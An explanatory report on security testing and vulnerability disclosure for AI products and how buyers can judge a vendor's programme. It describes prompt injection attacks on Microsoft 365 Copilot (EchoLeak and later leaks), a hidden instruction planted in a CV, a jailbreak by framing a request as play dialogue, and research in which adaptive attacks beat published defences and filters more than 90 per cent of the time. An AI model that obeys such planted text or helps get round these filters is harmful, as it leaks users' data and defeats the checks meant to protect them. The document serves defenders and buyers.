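# Security testing and vulnerability disclosure for AI products, and how buyers can assess a vendor's programme

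## What an AI product is made of, how it can fail, and what a buyer sees

Security testing is the search for ways to make a product fail, ideally before an attacker finds them. In vulnerability disclosure, outsiders report such failures to the company responsible, which then fixes them and tells its customers. Software companies have done both for decades. Organisations now also buy AI products, which are software or online services that depend on an AI model, such as assistants that answer questions about company files and agents that carry out tasks for a user. The companies that sell these products, called vendors, commonly assure buyers that they test their products and fix what people report, but buyers have few ways to check.

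### The parts of an AI product

A model is only one part of a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes GPT-5, a model that processes text, images and audio, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. Most vendors rent another company's model over the internet and build a product around it, such as an office assistant or a customer-service chatbot. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 prominent AI agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that only the leading AI companies and Chinese developers ran models of their own. Most of the others relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

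Suppose an employee asks an AI office assistant to summarise the week's correspondence with a client. The product first checks the employee's account to see which mailboxes it may open. Its application code then searches those mailboxes and pastes the relevant messages into a prompt, the text sent to the model, along with standing instructions that the vendor wrote and the employee never sees. The model runs on a hosting company's servers and returns text. If that text is a request to use a tool, for instance to send a message, the application code calls the tool and passes the result back to the model.

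*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) observes that one company seldom controls all of this. When the vendor rents its model, control is typically split as follows.

| Part | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Turns a prompt into text or a request to use a tool | The model company; the vendor chooses which model to rent |
| Application code | Assembles the prompt, filters text, decides which requests to carry out | The vendor |
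| Retrieved data | Supplies emails, files and web pages for the prompt | The customer stores much of it, the vendor's code selects from it, and outsiders write some of it |
| Connected tools | Send messages, search the web, change records | Whoever operates each tool; the vendor connects it and the customer may switch it on |
| User accounts | Determine whose data and permissions the product uses | The customer's administrators, within settings the vendor provides |
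| Hosting | Runs the application and the model | One or more cloud companies |

Responsibility is harder to divide than control. Microsoft's guidance to customers starts from the rule that whoever performs a task generally has to secure it. For its own Copilot assistants, Microsoft accepts operational responsibility for the full application stack and leaves customers to set policies and configure the product. With several companies involved, the rule takes more work to apply. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), the work of an industry body called the Coalition for Secure AI, goes through a case in which an attacker's text gets past a chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database:

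- The model company answers for the model's susceptibility to such text and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The cloud platform answers for the isolation that contains the damage.
- The application developer answers for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data.
- The organisation that deployed the chatbot answers for classifying that data and deciding what the chatbot could reach.

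CoSAI expects each company to blame another if they have not agreed how to divide responsibility. Its framework is not binding, and it leaves penalties and remedies to contracts and regulation, so a buyer who wants this division has to negotiate it.

Buyers see less of the hosting than of any other part of an AI product. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent widely used AI services about two million prompts containing unique web addresses and login credentials as bait. According to a newsletter summary of the work, *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), outsiders opened the addresses and used the credentials. Dragos reported evidence that intruders had broken into providers, and that companies selling model hosting on marketplaces had accessed customers' prompts without authorisation. A vendor that rents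 its model through such a marketplace could expose its customers' text without any fault in its own code.

People can also use the same model by many routes. Claude, for example, is available through a website, through a programming interface and inside other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *FLARE-AI*). Whoever fixes a problem needs to know the model's name, the version and the route, because the fault may be in the model, and so in many products, or only in the code that one vendor put around it.

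### Flaws, vulnerabilities and incidents

Longpre and colleagues use "flaw" as the broadest term, for any condition or behaviour that lets an AI system violate a stated or implied policy on safety or security. A flaw can exist without an attacker. For example, an airline chatbot that would describe a discount the airline does not offer has a flaw, even if no passenger ever asks about it.

An incident is a real event in which harm, loss or a policy violation occurred. CoSAI cites the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a customer information that contradicted the airline's bereavement policy. The airline declined to honour what the chatbot had said, and a Canadian tribunal made it pay the customer $812.02.

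A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to breach security, for example to read data or take actions without permission. In June 2025 the security company Aim disclosed a critical one, which it called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a user's work email and files. The attacker only had to send an email. When Copilot later processed it, instructions inside the email could make Copilot pass company data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) reports that the attack got past several defences, including a filter Microsoft had built to catch such instructions. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reported that Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. EchoLeak has a CVE, a public identifier that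 customers' security tools use to find affected software. It also has a security advisory, a public notice in which a vendor explains what a vulnerability affects and what customers should do.

EchoLeak worked by prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material that an AI system reads, so that the system follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it for interview.

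A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce what its safety rules forbid. For example, an assistant might refuse to draft a threatening letter for an employee, but write it when the employee calls it dialogue for a play. The distinction between jailbreaks and injections matters to an employer because a jailbreak requires a user who wants to misuse the product, whereas anyone who can email the staff can attempt an injection. Users can also get a product to agree to absurd deals without breaking any safety rule. CoSAI mentions a car dealership whose chatbot agreed to sell a customer a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1.

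### Where older security ideas come under strain

Ordinary software follows instructions that programmers wrote, and the same input normally gives the same result. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study of how vendors treat reports of AI vulnerabilities, contrasts this with AI systems, which operate on probabilistic rules learned from data. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and products usually choose among the likely ones with some randomness. The same question can therefore get different answers, and an attack that fails once can work when repeated.

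Because one harmless result proves little, testers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve a defined bad outcome under stated conditions. Even a low rate can be dangerous when an attacker makes many attempts. If a malicious email worked once in a thousand attempts, and each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent it to 2,000 mailboxes would have about an 86 per cent chance of at least one success.

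The other strain concerns repair. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can fix this completely with parameterised queries, which keep commands and user text apart so that the database never runs the text. A language model has no such boundary. It receives the vendor's instructions, the employee's question and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, from which it predicts the next token.

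Vendors can mark which passages are data, look for suspicious content, and train a model to favour genuine instructions. These measures can make an attack less likely to work, but David C thinks it quite possible that none will ever end the problem. He writes that a system may be a poor use for a language model if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Microsoft's Copilot assistants have had more data leaks since EchoLeak, which is consistent with that warning. In June 2026 researchers disclosed SearchLeak, which could expose emails, files and one-time login codes once a victim clicked a link, as described in ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026). Another data leak, CoSnitch, followed in August. In December, Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) described three more ways to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by email, none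 of which needed a click. Microsoft had fixed all three between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real attacks, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

A new route to the same kind of leak does not mean that the earlier repair failed. Some of the flaws in these attack chains were in ordinary web code, which programmers can fix permanently. Copilot also gets an unusual amount of attention from researchers, some of whom, like Simonovich, work for companies that sell AI security products. A rival assistant with no published vulnerabilities may be safer, or researchers may not have looked for any.

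### An example buyer

Suppose a firm of 2,000 people is choosing an AI assistant for its staff. The assistant would read their email and files, answer questions about them, and send messages on request. Its vendor rents the model from a larger AI company. Access to private material and the ability to send messages make the assistant useful, but they also make a successful prompt injection more harmful. A stranger could send an email with instructions that cause the model to read the firm's files and send their contents out through the messaging tool.

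Before it signs, the firm will normally receive:

- a trust page, where the vendor lists its certificates and security policies;
- certificates and audit reports, often including a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant judges whether the vendor designed its stated security controls suitably and, in a Type II report, whether they worked over a period;
- answers to the firm's security questionnaire, which the vendor's own staff write;
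- a summary of a penetration test (a time-limited attempt by hired testers to break into a defined system) or, less often, of AI red teaming, which is adversarial testing of an AI system's behaviour as well as its code;
- a trial account, which gives black-box access, meaning that the firm can send inputs and see outputs but has no view of weights, code or logs.

HubSpot's Breeze agents, which Staufer and colleagues examined closely, came with much of this package. HubSpot had compliance certifications and a trust centre, and it disclosed that PacketLabs had carried out a penetration test, but it published neither the method nor the results. The imbalance was similar across the 30 agents in the wider index. Only 5 had no documented compliance standard, but 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no information on third-party testing. These counts cover public material up to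 the end of 2025, and a large customer may get more under a confidentiality agreement. CoSAI thinks buyers should ask for more, including red-team results, model documentation and an inventory of software components.

Channels for outsiders to report flaws are more common than published test results, but far from universal. Eighteen of the 30 agents had a vulnerability disclosure programme (a published channel and rules for reporting flaws) or a bug bounty, which also pays for valid reports. In their broader sample of 264 AI vendors, Piao and colleagues found that 36 per cent had no reporting channel.

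The firm will not receive the vendor's source code or the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. It will seldom see full test results, which would show what the testers tried, how often each attack worked and what the vendor left unrepaired. It also will not see logs of incidents at other customers, so it cannot tell whether a clean record reflects good security or poor detection. Vendors have defensible reasons for withholding this information, because a list of unrepaired weaknesses would help attackers and other customers' logs are confidential. The firm may not be able to see repairs either. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported that Microsoft fixed CoSnitch on its own servers. A customer cannot inspect a change made there.

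The vendor's knowledge is also incomplete. It rents the model, so it usually cannot inspect the weights either, and it does not know which of the firm's confidential folders are open to all staff by mistake. Staufer and colleagues call this kind of agent a joint product of the platform and the business that deploys it, with neither able to see fully what the other contributed.

### Four views on what to rely on

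There are four broad views on what the firm should rely on in place of the knowledge it lacks. The first is that an AI product is software, so the firm can trust a vendor with sound ordinary security practice, including an established process for receiving, repairing and announcing vulnerabilities. Its supporters argue that a data leak matters just as much whether the attacker went through a database or a model. The second is that learned behaviour needs its own tests and reporting channels, with a safe harbour, which is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its testing rules in good faith. The third is that outside examiners should inspect the product and certify what they find, because the vendor's word is not enough on either ordinary security or learned behaviour. The fourth, close to David C's, is that some attacks will succeed whatever the vendor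 does, so the buyer should limit what the assistant can read and do.

These views differ on three questions of fact. The first is how vendors handle reports of AI flaws. If existing channels already get such flaws fixed, the case for separate ones is weaker. The second is how much the firm can check from outside, using a trial account and the public record. It needs an auditor more if it can check little itself. The third is whether testing and disclosure programmes reduce incidents. If they do so only slightly, the firm's money is better spent on limiting the damage.

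## The view that ordinary software security practice is enough

The case for judging an AI vendor like any other software vendor is based on the outcomes of attacks. A customer whose files are stolen suffers the same loss whether the attacker typed commands into a database or hid instructions in an email to a language model. Piao and colleagues describe this as an outcome-oriented perspective, in which a vulnerability is a way to break a security property, such as the confidentiality of data, and the mechanism matters less. If that is right, a vendor can handle vulnerabilities in AI products with the engineers who already repair its software, the scale it uses to rank vulnerabilities and its routine for telling customers.

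Vendors' disclosure policies offer some support for this view. Vendors whose policies mention AI vulnerabilities nearly always accept reports of a broken security property, such as access to another customer's data, but most refuse reports of jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues think that most vendors take the outcome view, because few have written separate rules for AI. That inference is weak, because many of the vendors that don't mention AI have no channel for reporting vulnerabilities of any kind.

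The way AI products are built also supports this view, because the parts around the model can fail in ways that programmers have understood for decades. A firm that accepted the view would mainly assess how well a vendor runs penetration testing and coordinated disclosure.

### How a penetration test works

A penetration test begins with a written scope. The vendor and the testers agree which systems the testers may attack, on which dates and from which accounts, and what they must not do, such as read real customers' data. They also agree how much the testers will know beforehand. Testers without inside information imitate an outside attacker, but those given the source code and several user accounts usually find more in the same time. For the office assistant in the example, a sensible scope would include the web application, the connections to customers' mail and files, the vendor's cloud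 accounts, and the systems where its programmers store and build the code.

The testers first map what they can reach and run automated scanners for known weaknesses. They then search manually for weaknesses the scanners miss, for instance by logging in as an employee of one customer and trying to open another customer's document. When an attack works, they take it only far enough to show that the weakness is real.

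For each finding, the testers' report gives a severity, the exact steps to reproduce it, evidence such as a screenshot, and a suggested repair. The vendor's engineers make the repairs, normally starting with the most severe findings. The testers then do a retest, repeating the same steps on the repaired system and marking each finding as open or closed. A buyer should ask for the retest result as well as the test summary, because the holes described in the summary may still be there. The buyer should also check the scope of the test, because a clean report on a website is no evidence about the vendor's cloud accounts if the testers weren't allowed to test them.

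### How coordinated disclosure works

A penetration test usually lasts a few weeks at most, but outsiders can find a vulnerability on any day of the year. Two international standards describe what a vendor should do when they report one. ISO/IEC 29147 deals with the vendor's contact with the outside world, which means receiving reports and publishing advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 deals with the internal work of investigating and repairing. The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between researchers and vendors, publishes a more practical guide to the whole process. A report normally passes through these steps:

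1. The researcher finds the vendor's published contact. Many vendors put it in security.txt, a small text file at a standard address on their website. OpenAI, for example, accepts encrypted incident reports and runs a bug bounty.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report, ideally within a few days, so that the researcher knows somebody has read it.
3. In triage, the vendor's staff reproduce the problem, decide whether it is a vulnerability, and work out which products and versions it affects.
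4. They score its severity, usually on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System's scale from 0 to 10. The score depends on such things as whether the attacker needs an account, whether a victim has to click on something, and how much data the attacker could take. A score of 9 or more counts as critical.
5. Engineers write a fix, check that it works, and look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code.
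6. The vendor, or another body with authority to do so, assigns a CVE.
7. The vendor releases the fix with a security advisory, which lists the affected versions and usually credits the researcher.

Researchers keep the details private while this goes on, but most set a deadline. By default, the CERT Coordination Center publishes 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, even if there is no fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in other companies' software, allows 90 days. A deadline pressures vendors that would otherwise leave a report unanswered, but it can expose customers before a fix is available. The Center also acts as a go-between when one vulnerability affects several companies, which is likely when many vendors rent the same model.

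This process has already worked for some AI vulnerabilities. EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, led to a CVE and an advisory. Cursor has fixed prompt injection vulnerabilities in its code editor under a policy that does not mention AI.

### Attacks through ordinary weaknesses

Two incidents with a very wide reach support the view more directly, because in neither did the attacker need to deceive a model.

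The first concerned Drift, a chatbot from the company Salesloft that businesses put on their websites to turn visitors into sales leads. Drift needs access to a customer's other systems, particularly Salesforce, where many companies keep client records. It gets that access through OAuth tokens, digital keys that let one online service use an account at another without a password. Between March and June 2025, an attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that the attacker later got into Drift's hosting environment at Amazon and took the customers' tokens (SecurityWeek, 2025).

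*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* put the number of affected customers at up to 700. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attacker also held tokens for hundreds of other services that customers had connected to Salesloft, including Slack, Google Workspace and OpenAI.

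Salesloft acted quickly but told customers too little. On 20 August it worked with Salesforce to revoke all the tokens that linked Drift to Salesforce. Its notice that day asked customers to reconnect the two products but, as Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out, did not indicate that anyone had stolen tokens. Salesloft also indicated at first that customers who did not use Salesforce were unaffected. Google's researchers did not advise customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised until 28 August, so some customers lost eight days in which they could have revoked theirs. CyberScoop reported that even after Salesloft published Mandiant's findings, it had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account or reached the tokens from there.

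The second incident concerned LiteLLM, free software that lets a program send requests to more than a hundred models through one interface. Developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the public library of Python packages. On 24 March 2026 an attacker uploaded two malicious versions, which searched the computers they ran on for passwords and cloud keys and sent them to the attacker.

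LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer traced the cause to their own build system, the automated chain that tests and publishes new versions. The system downloaded Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had compromised, without specifying a version. All the build steps shared one environment, which also held LiteLLM's long-lived publishing credentials, so the compromised scanner could read them. The attackers then used the credentials to publish under LiteLLM's name. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives the fullest account.

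PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes between the package's upload and quarantine. LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, though it told anyone who had installed the package during a period of more than five hours to check their systems. Automated systems download the same package many times, so the number of victims is uncertain. The security company CloudSEK estimated that the theft exposed some 2,500 organisations, but SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports CloudSEK's caution that the figure is a reconstruction of exposure and needs independent verification.

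The repair followed the ordinary routine. Thirteen users reported the package to PyPI, the first of them 79 minutes after the upload. One, Callum McMahon, used Claude to confirm the malicious code and find PyPI's security contact, according to Willison (2026). LiteLLM replaced its credentials, hired Mandiant, paused releases, and on 30 March published a clean version from a rebuilt system. The malicious code was in two numbered versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, so any customer could search for it. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), customers who ran its official container image, which packages the software with everything it needs, were safe because the image used fixed versions of its components.

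LiteLLM was compromised again seven months later. In May 2026 a configuration file containing a master key to one of its internal tools had ended up in a public code repository. Staff noticed, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but never revoked it. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explains that an attacker used the key on 10 October to obtain the GitHub token of the organisation's owner, and on 21 October published a malicious version through LiteLLM's own release system. Normally a special account, locked to a physical device in the office, had to approve each release, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to release fixes faster. This time the container images were malicious too. Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about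 49,000 downloads. The attacker was trying out stolen cloud credentials within hours.

Supporters of this view can fairly say that testing a model's behaviour would not have stopped any of these attacks. Shorter-lived credentials, prompt revocation and fixed component versions would have stopped some of them or reduced the damage. But the incidents do not show what share of attacks on AI products takes this form. Anyone who downloads a malicious package can examine its code, and bulk exports leave entries in a log, but a model that reveals a file in an ordinary-looking reply may leave no trace that anyone would notice.

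These incidents also complicate the advice to trust a vendor with sound practices. After March, LiteLLM published a sensible programme of reform that could reasonably have impressed a buyer in April. The failure in May came from a routine task that somebody did not finish. Buyers need evidence that a vendor carries out its procedures month after month, which a Type II SOC 2 report is supposed to supply. They should also check that penetration tests cover code repositories and build systems, because testing only Drift's chatbot or LiteLLM's interface would have missed the routes these attackers took.

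### Duties that the law already imposes

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies the outcome view in law. It covers "products with digital elements", from baby monitors to computer programs. Its reporting duties depend on what an attacker has done to the product, regardless of whether the attack went through a model.

The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must now report any vulnerability in its product that an attacker is actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines:

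| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Notification with an initial assessment | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available | Within one month after the 72-hour notification |

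These reports go to national cybersecurity response teams and to ENISA. The Act separately requires the manufacturer to inform affected users. But a vulnerability that a researcher finds before any attacker uses it does not trigger the duty to report. EchoLeak probably would not have triggered it, because there were no known attacks on customers.

From 11 December 2027, the Act's wider rules on handling vulnerabilities will require manufacturers to keep a list of their software components, test their products regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay, publish information about the ones they have fixed, and follow a coordinated disclosure policy with a contact address for reports.

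Many AI products are hosted services, which the Act covers only in part. It treats processing on remote servers as part of a product if the manufacturer designed it, or had it designed under its responsibility, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. If the example firm's assistant comes with a desktop or phone app, the app is a product, and the vendor's own servers behind it probably count as part of it. An assistant that staff use only through a web browser generally falls outside the Act, although another EU law, the NIS2 directive, imposes security and incident-reporting duties on many cloud providers. A model the vendor rents from another company may also fall outside the Act, because the vendor did not design it.

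Two American state laws deal specifically with AI, but they apply to few vendors. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train frontier models (those that take the most computing power) to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and covers only large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Both laws address catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause many deaths. A leak of one firm's email would not normally qualify, and a vendor that rents its model is not a frontier developer. The example firm therefore cannot rely on the law to make its vendor report a leak, and should write a notification deadline into the contract.

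### Where AI systems fit the process badly

The ordinary process for handling software vulnerabilities relies on repeatable proof of the flaw, a patch that definitely fixes it and a version number. With AI systems, one or more of these is often missing.

The question of proof first arises in triage, because an attack on a language model may not work every time. Piao and colleagues found that Meta's policy excluded AI issues that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Defenders of ordinary practice reply that conventional software has intermittent faults too, for instance when two operations run in the wrong order, and that engineers deal with these by counting how often they occur. This is a good answer for triage, because a researcher who extracted a confidential file on 3 attempts out of 40 has shown that the file can leak.

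This view is less convincing for retesting. Suppose an attack worked on 10 per cent of attempts, the vendor changed something, and the testers then failed 20 times in a row. If the change had no effect and the attempts were independent, the chance of 20 failures would still be 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. The testers would need 29 failures in a row to bring that below 5 per cent. For an attack that worked on 1 per cent of attempts, they would need 299. Software can easily run that many attempts, but a penetration tester who repeats the original steps once and marks the finding as closed has learned very little. Even a long run of failures is evidence only about the wording the testers tried, and an attacker can rephrase the attack.

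The objection that model flaws have no definite patch is harder to answer. According to OpenAI's policy, as Piao and colleagues quote it, model security issues do not suit a bug bounty because they are not separate vulnerabilities that engineers can fix directly. Defenders of ordinary security practice respond that a vendor can often repair the code around the model instead. If hidden instructions cause an assistant to put company data in a web address, the vendor can stop the assistant from opening outside addresses, which closes that route whatever the model does. Several of the Copilot leaks depended on faults in this surrounding code.

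Such a repair is not always possible, because sometimes the customer is paying for the dangerous function. The example firm wants its assistant to read email and send messages. The vendor could require an employee to approve every message, which would be less convenient, but it cannot write a rule that reliably separates the messages an employee wanted from those that a stranger's email prompted. Defenders tend to respond that all software ships with some known risk. GitHub's policy, for example, accepts a low risk as a trade-off between security and usability. Piao and colleagues are more critical, and read statements like OpenAI's as a sign that vendors are selling products they know they can never fix, or at least not directly. They compare this with the software industry's old habit, which the security engineer Ross Anderson summed up as "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version three".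 The comparison may be too generous to AI vendors, since a third version of ordinary software could at least remove the original fault for good.

Version numbers are the remaining difficulty. A company worried about LiteLLM in March could search its computers for two specific versions, but a customer of a hosted assistant has nothing to search. The assistant's behaviour depends on the model, the vendor's standing instructions, its filters and the connected tools, and the vendor or the model company can change any of these overnight. Longpre and colleagues also found that most of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed had no standard fields for the version and route that developers need.

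The defenders have a stronger reply here, because the problem comes more from hosting than from AI. Customers of online payroll or email services have not seen version numbers for years either, and a vendor can still issue a CVE for a fault it repaired on its own servers, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. Some model companies offer dated versions that do not change for a stated period. A careful vendor can stay on one, repeat its security tests before moving to the next, and keep a dated record of changes to its instructions and filters. Staying on a fixed version would apply the lesson of March 2026, when LiteLLM's build system accepted whatever version of Trivy it received. A buyer can ask whether the vendor takes these steps.

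The outcome argument covers less than its supporters sometimes suggest, because it is about security breaches. It does little for a company like Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a customer wrong information without any attacker involved. Piao and colleagues note that nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the spelling in false or abusive text. Some vendors see a chatbot's false statements in much the same way, as a matter of quality, but Air Canada still had to pay for its chatbot's error.

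Even within security, the argument shows how a vendor should treat a leak once somebody has found it, but not that the usual methods will find it. A penetration tester could check every login page and database query, never send the assistant a hostile email, and truthfully report no critical findings on a product with a vulnerability like EchoLeak.

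## The view that AI products need their own security testing

A prompt injection can succeed even when all the ordinary software works as its programmers intended. Suppose a stranger's email causes the example firm's assistant to send a client's contract to an outside address. The employee had logged in properly, the assistant opened only files that the employee had permission to read, and the messaging tool received a correctly formed request from an authorised account. A tester can find this weakness only by sending the assistant hostile text and watching what it does.

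Supporters of this view want evidence about the product's behaviour as well as its code. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guides, says on its *Red Teaming* page that traditional application security practices are no longer sufficient for organisations that use AI agents in critical work.

Few people who hold this view would give up ordinary penetration tests. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) complain that AI red teams tend to test a model by itself and ignore the application, data and people around it. They want AI testers to learn from security teams' decades of experience.

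### What to attack, and what counts as a failure

A testing programme starts with a threat model, a written account of who might attack the product, what they could reach and what they would want. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a team testing a bank. Lockpicks are essential for testing the building, but they would look suspicious on someone trying to talk their way past the staff. If the tools and methods do not match the bank's priorities, the team may miss the real weaknesses and leave the bank with a false sense of security.

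For the office assistant, the threat model should list every place where a stranger's words could reach the model, such as emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents and web pages. It should also list everything the assistant can do with an employee's permissions, because an attacker who controls the model can do the same. Testing only whether the rented model will write abusive text does not cover this risk. Majumdar and colleagues would start earlier, while the vendor is still deciding what to build, by asking what the system must never do.

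The testers then turn these concerns into outcomes they can check. "The assistant leaks data" is too vague, because two testers could disagree about whether a reply counted, but a program can detect whether text from the salary file reaches an address outside the firm.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used definitions of this kind in a public competition. Each of their 41 scenarios specified the user's harmless request, where the attacker could put text, and the harmful action the attacker had to cause. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email in the inbox contains the attack. The attacker wins if the assistant marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary.

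In most scenarios the attacker also had to hide the attack. This is realistic, since an employee who sees a normal-looking summary has no reason to report a problem. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the agent's final reply revealed the attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that an attacker's text can also mislead a model used as a judge, and they checked all their own successful attacks by hand.

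### Attackers who adapt to the defences

The easiest way to test an AI product is to run a fixed list of known attack prompts against it. The vendor can then adjust the product until every prompt on the list fails, and report an attack success rate near zero. Nasr and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each defence. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their creators' own tests, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

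The automated attacks ran in a loop in which software wrote a batch of attack texts, scored how close each came to the bad outcome, and used the most promising ones to write the next batch. Two of the defences try to keep a model on its task by marking the text it should trust or by repeating the user's request. Attacks from a standard fixed set succeeded against them as little as 1 per cent of the time, but the automated attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. For a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. The researchers also attacked four filters that scan text for signs of an attack. They beat three of them, including Google's commercial product Model Armor, more than 90 per cent of the time, and the fourth 71 per cent of the time.

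More than 500 people attacked the same kinds of defences in an online competition, and they did better than the automated search. On a selected subset of cases, the search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every case. A large group has an advantage over a single program, but real products also face many attackers.

These figures come from tests with a very strong attacker. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power, and their search used the filters' confidence scores, which a stranger emailing the firm would not see. They accept that filters are useful in practice for stopping some unsophisticated attacks. But the study still gives buyers good reason to discount a low rate of successful attacks from a fixed list, because several of these defences had looked strong until someone tried hard to beat them.

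An AI product will almost certainly do well in a security test that uses the wrong list of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks from their competition that had all worked on Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, but not on any closed model they tested. A tester who ran those 95 against an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, should expect a success rate of about zero. Yet participants in the same competition had successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

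### Why the number of tries matters

To see what an attack success rate means for a persistent attacker, suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

At 1 per cent per try, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

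| Success rate per try | Chance over 10 tries | Chance over 100 tries | Chance over 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Cutting the success rate of email attacks from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent is a real improvement, but an attacker can offset it by sending ten times as many emails. This takes very little effort unless the product limits repeated attempts or somebody notices them. Testers should therefore record whether the vendor's monitoring raised an alarm, and after how many attempts.

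Real attempts are seldom independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the other 99. The average rate is 1 per cent, but someone who repeats the attack 100 times in a scenario picked at random still has only a 1 per cent chance of success, not the 63 per cent the formula gives. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts, because p rises over successive attempts. VentureBeat reports that in Promptfoo's independent tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, jailbreaks succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time at baseline and 78.5 per cent of the time in conversations with several turns.

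Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, as SuperAlign reproduces them, show that repeated attacks can succeed far less often than the formula for independent tries predicts. An automated attacker targeted an agent that operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without added safeguards, the attacker succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time with one try and 78.6 per cent of the time with 200. If each try had carried an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, the attacker would have reached 79 per cent after eight tries and near certainty long before 200. Some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. A buyer should ask for the measured rate at several numbers of tries, because extrapolating from the single-try rate is risky.

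Buyers also need to know whether a success rate is a share of attempts, submissions or scenarios. Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging, and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2 per cent of attempts but 12.8 per cent of submissions. Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 0.41 per cent for adaptive attacks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 when it writes code, with 200 attempts in each scenario. Buyers should ask whether such a figure is a share of attempts or of scenarios. If 0.41 per cent of attempts succeed, an attacker with 200 independent attempts has about a 56 per cent chance of at least one success. If attacks succeeded in only 0.41 per cent of scenarios, the product resisted all 200 attempts in more than 99 per cent of them, which is a strong result.

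### Baselines, repairs and retests

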